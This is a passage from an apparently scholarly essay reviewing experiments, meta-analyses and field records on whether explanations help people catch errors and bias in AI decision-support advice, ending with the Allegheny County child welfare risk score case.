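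Results on wrong advice need to be read alongside results on right advice. If an AI gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, someone who rejected them all would catch every error but lose the 80 right answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research on how people engage with explanations for measuring only overreliance (accepting wrong advice), and for not comparing people's decisions with what they would have decided without the AI.

 

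The models of reliance that the same paper favours compare decisions on each case with and without the AI. A simple way to do this is to ask people for an answer first and then let them revise it. In one such experiment, described by Buijsman, Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were fake, then showed them the verdict of an AI that was right 86% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI. So people can reject far too much advice as well as too little.

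Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2024 and used real or simulated AI systems that did one narrow task. The explanations usually highlighted words or parts of an image, or gave one short reason. A current language model can argue for its answer at length, which may make it more persuasive. In 2026, Shi and colleagues observed that people caught fewer errors when they read a model's suggested answers and reasons, so there is no sign there that the problem has gone away.

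### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

In many early studies, explanations seemed to help because the AI was much better at the task than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists one study in which people alone spotted deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI alone reached 87%, and people working with the AI and its explanations reached 75%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI would have raised their accuracy, even if it taught them nothing.

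Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 65%. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer. The bonus scheme for the reviews paid extra for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach just by copying the AI.

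People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. People who also saw the explanation were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine gains and losses. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, but a loan officer usually doesn't get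 that feedback.

The AI's confidence was also unusually informative. On each set of reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them in the half where it was less confident. Someone who read more carefully whenever confidence fell below about 89% would have been alert for nearly all of them. This left little for explanations to add, though they might help more with a system that makes its mistakes with high confidence.

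For some participants, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand instead of using LIME. More of these participants called the explanations useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews), but their answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants' comments help explain why. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlighted words to read the text faster.

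### Explanations of biased advice

In a 2024 study that Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether learning that a system relied on gender helps people overrule it. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

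The researchers built two simple models that gave the same answers on all 14 biographies but used different words to reach them. One used only words about the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other used only words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". Some participants saw the words that had influenced the job-based model, some saw those that had influenced the gender-based model, and some saw no explanation. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be faithful, so unfaithfulness cannot account for the results.

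Neither explanation improved accuracy, which was 59.5% without one, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words, differences small enough to be chance. According to Gallaga, people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw job-related ones, because they suspected bias. But their overrides were no more accurate. They became more likely to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one.

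Highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly classified professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often when the professor was a woman. With the highlighting, the gap was 9.7 points. An organisation might want this result, but the highlighting only changed how the errors were distributed and did not make participants better at finding them.

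The job-related words are more worrying. People rated that model fairer than the gender-based one, at 3.5 out of 5 against 2.5, and the gaps between men and women widened. Yet both models gave identical advice, including the same stereotyped errors. A loan officer who saw only income and debts in an explanation could be similarly reassured, even if the system was harder on one group than another.

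Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested explanations that hid the bias altogether. Participants, playing hiring managers, made 60 choices between two candidates, each with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. During the middle 20 choices, an "AI assistant" that was really a fixed rule recommended a candidate. In the 14 pairs of a man and a woman, it always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. About half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

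The explanation was false, because the rule used only gender in those pairs and no change in education would have changed the recommendation. Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations made no significant difference. When the researchers asked participants if they had noticed anything about the tool, only 8 of 294 mentioned any systematic bias. The question was optional, so a few more may have noticed bias but not reported it.

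Participants could have discovered the rule by counting how many recommendations favoured each gender. If men and women were equally likely to win each pair, all 14 recommendations would favour the same gender only about one time in 8,000. The participants had the evidence they needed for Norvig's kind of check, but they saw it one pair at a time and had no reason to count.

Participants made the last 20 choices without help, and the results were unexpected. Those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suspect that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because participants vaguely sensed that something was wrong. The finding is based on 130 people in four groups, so it needs repeating. Even if it holds, the effect would be only partly good, because a manager who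 overcorrects is still choosing by gender.

Counterfactual explanations may do better in other settings. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which they reduced overreliance by 21% compared with scores for the importance of each feature. This compares two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how either compares with advice alone.

### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

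*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) proposes a reason why explanations so often fail. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, finding a way through a maze may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. By contrast, a list of the features behind a prediction of reoffending does not tell a judge whether the defendant will reoffend, even if the list is accurate.

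On this account, whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to the quality of individual decisions. A route through a maze is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, regardless of how the AI found it. Fok and Weld limit the claim to decisions people make with AI advice, and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a system.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests from earlier studies. In five, people given explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, and the explanations could plausibly account for the improvement. All five explanations made answers easier to check, for example by showing a route through a maze or evidence for the answer to a trivia question. However, Fok and Weld knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern is suggestive but does not test the theory.

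Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, provided a more direct test by changing how hard it was to check the answer. They assume that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version, let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, L what a wrong answer costs the person, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile when

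c < p × L.

For example, if the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it lowers the effort of checking from above this limit to below it. If the effort was already below the limit, or stays above it, the explanation should make little difference.

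Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a simulated AI that was usually right on 80% of the mazes. In the main comparison, half saw only its answer and half also saw its route highlighted. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. The results mostly fitted the theory:

- On small mazes, which people could solve easily, highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and also improved overall accuracy.
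- On medium-sized mazes, the researchers expected a reduction but did not find one.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than having no explanation, although they described the same route. Following them was too much work.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze reduced overreliance.

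These are the clearest results in favour of explanations, because the researchers compared advice with and without them and focused on wrong advice. But the task was about as favourable to explanations as it could be, because every wrong answer had a visibly flawed explanation and participants needed no special knowledge to recognise the flaw. Real systems can give wrong answers with explanations that have no visible flaw.

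People also respond to the risk of error less neatly than the formula suggests. In a study by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman reports, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. They would have agreed with it some of the time anyway, because people often reach the same answer as the model by themselves. Even so, an eightfold increase in the stated error rate lowered agreement by only six percentage points.

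An explanation cannot show a loan officer that an applicant will repay, but it can point her to facts in the file that she can check, such as a missed payment in March or a fall in income. If the bank recorded the payment wrongly, or the fall was due to parental leave, she has a good reason to overrule the score. If the system gave the right facts the wrong weight, she has nothing to check the weight against. The ability to check the evidence probably also explains why quotations helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, who could compare a quotation directly with the sentence they were judging.

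The formula also depends on how much an error affects the person who checks. A bad loan may cost the bank thousands of dollars but have no consequences for the loan officer, who would have to spend her afternoon checking it. Making explanations easier to use will not help much if she has no reason to look at them.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Making wrong advice easy to check is not always enough to get people to reject it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested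 replacing a different ingredient. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the picture.

Few did. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tried what they call cognitive forcing, arranging the task so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. They tested three versions, in which people had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

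| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with explanation and cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Advice with an explanation raised overall accuracy by 14 percentage points but almost eliminated people's ability to find the right answer when the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing restored less than half of that lost ability. It left overall accuracy about the same, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made people follow right advice less often. A lender that cared mainly about overall accuracy would gain nothing from cognitive forcing, but one worried about rare and expensive errors might still find it worthwhile.

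No group in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so the results show what cognitive forcing adds to explained advice, but not whether the explanations helped or hurt. The advice alone may have caused the entire drop from 49% to 8%.

People disliked the designs that forced them to think and rated them as more complex, so an organisation that asked its staff which design they preferred might well choose the one with which they caught the fewest errors. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. On wrong advice, the forcing designs raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at identifying the ingredient.

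### Telling people where a system is weak

A different approach is to tell people in advance what a system is bad at. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger and colleagues (2025) told some participants, but not others, about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them. The informed participants performed better, particularly when the AI made errors. After using the system, they trusted it no less than the others did.

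This is closer to the general knowledge that Korteling and colleagues want people to have than to an explanation of one output. It also suggests that Fok and Weld's account is too narrow if it is meant to cover every kind of information about a system. People who know about a weakness can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong and focus on checking those, though no answer becomes easier to check. In terms of the formula, this knowledge raises p for some cases and lowers it for the rest, but does not reduce c. An officer who knew that the score was unreliable for applicants with a recent gap in employment would know which files to read closely. However, someone has to discover the weakness first, which usually takes testing or a record of past errors.

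Showing people how to reach an answer may also keep them more alert than giving them the answer. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave instructions for solving reasoning problems with one that supplied the answers. Direct answers encouraged people to rely on the chatbot, and those who had become used to them did worse when it later made mistakes. The instructions helped with the task rather than explaining the chatbot's reasoning, so the study is only indirect evidence about explanations.

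### Experiments with professionals

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars. A professional might recognise a bad reason that a layperson would miss. Three larger experiments tested professionals, but only the one with clinicians compared advice with and without explanations.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-ray.

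Without an AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points between the biased model's results may be chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 7 points to a harm of about 3. The heat maps may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them with the biased model were still much less accurate than they would have been without an AI.

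This is a serious problem for Robbins's suggestion that a physician might be able to use a heat map to judge whether a diagnosis is sound. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but a clinician still has to work out how they led to the diagnosis. In that respect, it is more like the written maze directions than the highlighted route. The clinicians were also working from written cases in an online survey, where they could not examine the patient or order another test.

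Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

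About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. Everyone with an AI saw a LIME-based explanation that graded each characteristic. In one example, one applicant got two pluses for being male and the other got two minuses for being female. The researchers also told people that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

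The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory "generic" AI. Those who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI's advice also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. Its advice influenced people even though they could read on the screen that an applicant had lost points for being a woman.

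Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Frequent overruling therefore does not prove that people are correcting the decisions that need it.

This experiment tested human oversight with explanations. Because everyone with an AI saw them, it can't show whether people would have followed the discriminatory advice even more often without them. Participants also had a financial reason to accept that advice, because the generic AI predicted performance more accurately (about 91% against 84.5%) and nobody earned anything for being fair. Real workplaces have similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view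 of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 study varied the quality of the AI, not the explanations. As Buijsman describes it, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on the task, clicked less, and did worse overall than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker AI but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

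When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the expected benefit of checking an answer falls by 40%, so recruiters have less reason to check. A recruiter who accepts every answer from the better AI gets 85 of 100 decisions right. A recruiter who works carefully with the weaker AI does better than that if she corrects more than 10 of its 25 errors per 100 decisions and adds none of her own. The result is an example of the control problem that Zerilli and colleagues describe, among professionals doing a task close to their ordinary work.

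An explanation might have kept these recruiters alert or given them another reason to relax. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the AI's accuracy and the presence of explanations, using professionals and running the study for longer than a single session. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies make even the simpler comparison of how fair hiring decisions are when made by people, by AI, and by people with AI.

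## What the experiments show when pooled

Experiments on explanations use different tasks, people and AI systems, which is partly why their results disagree. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones. It can detect an effect too small for any single experiment to show, and test whether results depend on something that varies between experiments, such as whether the AI was better at the task than the people.

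### A common scale and two tests

One experiment may report the percentage of right answers and another the average error in a house-price estimate. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, often Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. With ten people in each group, it reduces the result by about 4%.

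Suppose loan officers make 75% of decisions correctly with an AI and 70% without it, and individual officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then g is about 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same improvement would give a g of about 1, so a large g does not always mean many more correct decisions.

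Whether AI advice appears to help also depends on whether the combination is compared with the person alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Only the bird result shows complementarity, which means that the combination beat both the person and the AI.

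Comparing the combination of person and system with the person alone makes sense when law or ethics requires a person to decide. A bank that is free to let the system decide should compare the combination with the person or the system, whichever does better alone. Otherwise it might keep a reviewer who makes the decisions worse.

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which provided 370 effect sizes. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The next table breaks down this second comparison.

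| Results included | Effect sizes | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
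| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

The overall loss is partly due to the tasks that researchers chose. The AI alone did better than the person alone in about two thirds of the results. If it had done better in only half, the average would be close to zero, according to a rough calculation from the table. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 44% of the results.

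In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that people tend to keep their own answers, which does little harm when those answers are usually better than the AI's and a lot when they are usually worse. But this habit alone could not have raised the bird result to 90%. People must have some ability to recognise which answer is right if they do better with the AI than either does alone.

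The combination does worst against its benchmark when the AI outperforms the person, which is also when organisations have most reason to use AI. This poses a problem for the idea that a person should control an accurate AI system. The results improved over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this improvement cautiously and suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which people and AI complement each other.

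Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI classified the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person and left the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The average effect across all three was also positive, but too uncertain to rule out a loss. Gains were small or absent in the later routing trials with general-purpose models, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

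Explanations made no reliable difference. The average was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without, and the comparison with people alone gave a similarly small difference (0.62 and 0.65). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the kind of task, the division of labour, and how well the person and the AI each perform alone. However, the averages with and without explanations come largely from different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could have hidden a real benefit.

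### What explanations add to advice

A better way to isolate the effect of explanations is to pool experiments in which some people saw the AI's advice alone and others saw the same advice with an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt that used nine articles, only some of which included this comparison. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.07, and the interval for that average ran from −0.15 to 0.30. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would be expected to fall, was −0.59 to 0.74. An organisation that added explanations to its own system could therefore expect anything from a medium-sized loss to a fairly large gain.

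*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them used classification tasks, in which each answer is either right or wrong. People who saw explained advice did better than people with no aid (g = 0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw unexplained advice (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

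If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person without aid about 64 times in 100. With an effect of 0.09, a person with explained advice would outscore one with unexplained advice about 52 or 53 times in 100, where 50 means no difference. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. But the two averages draw on partly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would not give the exact share due to the advice.

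Even the small estimated benefit of explanations may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical problems were missing information about how researchers assigned participants to groups, and excluding participants after assigning them. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, which could be due to chance.

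In the comparison with no aid, by contrast, the studies with a low risk of bias found a larger benefit than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), although this difference could also be due to chance. Stricter standards therefore weaken the evidence that explanations add to the benefit of AI advice, but not the evidence that the advice helps people.

The data also do not show that one type of explanation is better than another. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, but that interval lies entirely within the other two.

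Haag suggests that the benefit of an explanation depends on how well its presentation fits the task. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this, since a highlighted route helped people reject wrong answers but written directions for the same route did not. A meta-analysis that sorted explanations by type would miss this difference. It would also average the few explanations that make an answer easy to check with the many that do not, so an average near zero does not mean every explanation is useless.

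### Explanations with and without outcome feedback

People who never learn which decisions were right have little chance of finding out when to trust a system or how to use its explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, therefore checked the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis for whether participants could learn. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the right answers during the main task.

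When people saw explanations without feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), but the interval included zero. The difference between the two conditions was about 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

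It makes sense that explanations would be more useful with feedback. Suppose a loan officer sees that a fall in income produced a low score, and later learns that the applicant repaid without difficulty. After several such cases, she might conclude that the system gives too much weight to short interruptions in income. She would need the outcomes to know that the system had been wrong and the explanations to see a possible reason.

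But the evidence comes from comparing studies, none of which varied whether people received feedback. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made complementarity easier. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes an obvious confounder less likely, but it can't rule out a combination of confounders or one that nobody recorded.

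The positive estimate also rests on only 24 effect sizes from a handful of studies. In one of these studies, by Bansal and colleagues, all participants received feedback. On beer reviews, they did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. A study can therefore contribute a positive result for "explanations with feedback" even though the explanations added nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both, or neither.

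In the three studies that had published data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely only when the task gave them informative signals. Learning this is sensible and raises accuracy, but it is different from learning to recognise the AI's mistakes. Someone who has learned only to follow the AI may catch fewer of them.

Many workplaces do not provide the feedback this sort of learning requires. A lender could let its officers practise on old applications, showing them the system's explanation and then what happened to the loan. But only approved applications have loan outcomes, so the officers would learn more about spotting bad approvals than unfair refusals.

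### Whether participants could have known better

Poor results in an experiment may be weak evidence of people's abilities if the researchers left out information that the task required. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can blame a loss of performance on human bias only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what participants were told. The best decision may still turn out badly. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is a good decision, even if the day stays dry.

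One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, with advice from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, and both kinds of mistake cost the participant the same. If 500 of 1,000 flights are late, the AI correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 punctual ones, so 80% of the flagged flights are late. If only 100 are late, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180, so only 31% of the flagged flights are late. The participant should avoid a flagged flight in the first case and book it in the second, but she cannot tell which case she is in. If she follows a wrong warning, the researchers might call it overreliance even though it was a reasonable guess.

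Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Another four were published with too little detail to tell. In many studies, researchers also judged participants by one standard and paid them by another. In at least 14, participants received a flat payment, which left them little financial reason to check the AI's advice.

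The 46 studies are a different sample from Vaccaro and colleagues' 74, although Berger and colleagues note some overlap. The objection weakens claims about why people did badly and how well they might do under better conditions, but it does not change the measured scores. If a bank gives its officers a score without telling them how often similar applicants default, they are in much the same position as the participants, and the poor results may be a fair guide to how they will perform.

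Outcome feedback can supply some of the missing information, but not much in 30 cases. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time would make only about six errors. A participant might learn roughly how reliable it is, but would have trouble learning which kinds of case it gets wrong.

### From average accuracy to control

Given these averages, a lender has good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer and an explanation to an accurate system will make its decisions more accurate. The averages are much weaker evidence about whether the reviewer can control the system, because the experiments mostly counted right answers. Suppose, as before, that people follow 64 of an AI's 80 right answers and reject 8 of its 20 wrong ones. If explanations lead them to follow 68 but reject only 4, total accuracy stays at 72%, yet people catch half as many errors. An explanation that helped people catch more errors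 but also made them reject more good advice could also leave accuracy unchanged.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. The most useful measures compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance comes close to measuring whether a person can resist bad advice, but only nine of the 22 studies reported it.

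Raees and Papangelis report that feature-based and example-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, while cognitive forcing improved it. They tallied the findings of a few studies instead of pooling effect sizes, so this is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis, but it fits Haag's small average effect. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople, who are mostly unlike the people who oversee AI systems at work.

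Averages also treat all errors as equally serious. Suppose an AI alone makes 100 ordinary errors in 1,000 cases, costing $1,000 each, and two severe ones, costing $100,000 each. With a reviewer, there are 120 ordinary errors but only one severe one. Accuracy falls from 89.8% to 87.9%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis, but the total cost falls from $300,000 to $220,000. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if it prevents a few very serious mistakes.

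These experiments were poorly suited to testing whether people prevent severe errors. If severe errors occur twice in 1,000 cases, a random set of 30 cases has only about a 6% chance of including one. Recruiting more participants would not help if they all saw the same 30 cases. Researchers could add severe errors deliberately, but participants would then see them far more often than at work and might be more alert.

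All 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis come from laboratory or online settings, and about 90% come from single-session studies. Over months, an officer might learn a system's weaknesses, or might grow complacent and stop reading the explanations. Participants usually saw one case at a time and could accept or reject the advice, but they could not audit past decisions, ask an applicant for more information or have the system switched off.

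## What records of deployed systems show

Staff who use an AI system at work can phone an applicant, consult a colleague or complain to a manager, and their mistakes affect real people. Records of their decisions can cover years instead of a single session, and show what people do under targets, strict rules and heavy caseloads. They also cover situations that researchers could not ethically create, such as when a technical fault showed wrong risk scores to people deciding whether a child was in danger.

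These records rarely show what explanations contribute. An organisation that introduces a system usually gives all staff the same screen, and often changes its training and procedures at the same time. To isolate the effect of explanations, it would have to give them to only some staff, preferably chosen at random. No organisation in the cases below did this, so whether an explanation would have helped is a matter of judgement.

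Explanations mainly improve an overseer's knowledge, which is only part of what she needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation, is in control of her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind wanders fails the third condition, however well she understands the system.

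### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the child welfare hotline staff who decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. The tool uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove each child from home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. It scores these risks from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

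For some time, a fault in the live database queries set some of the tool's inputs to zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

The workers did not simply follow the scores they saw. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30% if it was not. The tool also flagged some calls as needing a supervisor's approval to close. Workers closed 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged only because of the fault, so they were better than chance at picking out the wrong flags, but they still sent 57% of the wrongly flagged calls for investigation.

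The tool gave no explanation and did not display its inputs, but the workers had heard the call and could look up hundreds of items in the county's records, including a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. If the tool missed the earlier reports about a family, a worker could find them in the file. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

A worker could correct a wrong score without realising it was wrong, because reading the file and forming her own view would often lead her to the decision that the correct score supported. The workers did not ignore the tool altogether, though. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score was in the flagged range, up from 58% of comparable calls before.

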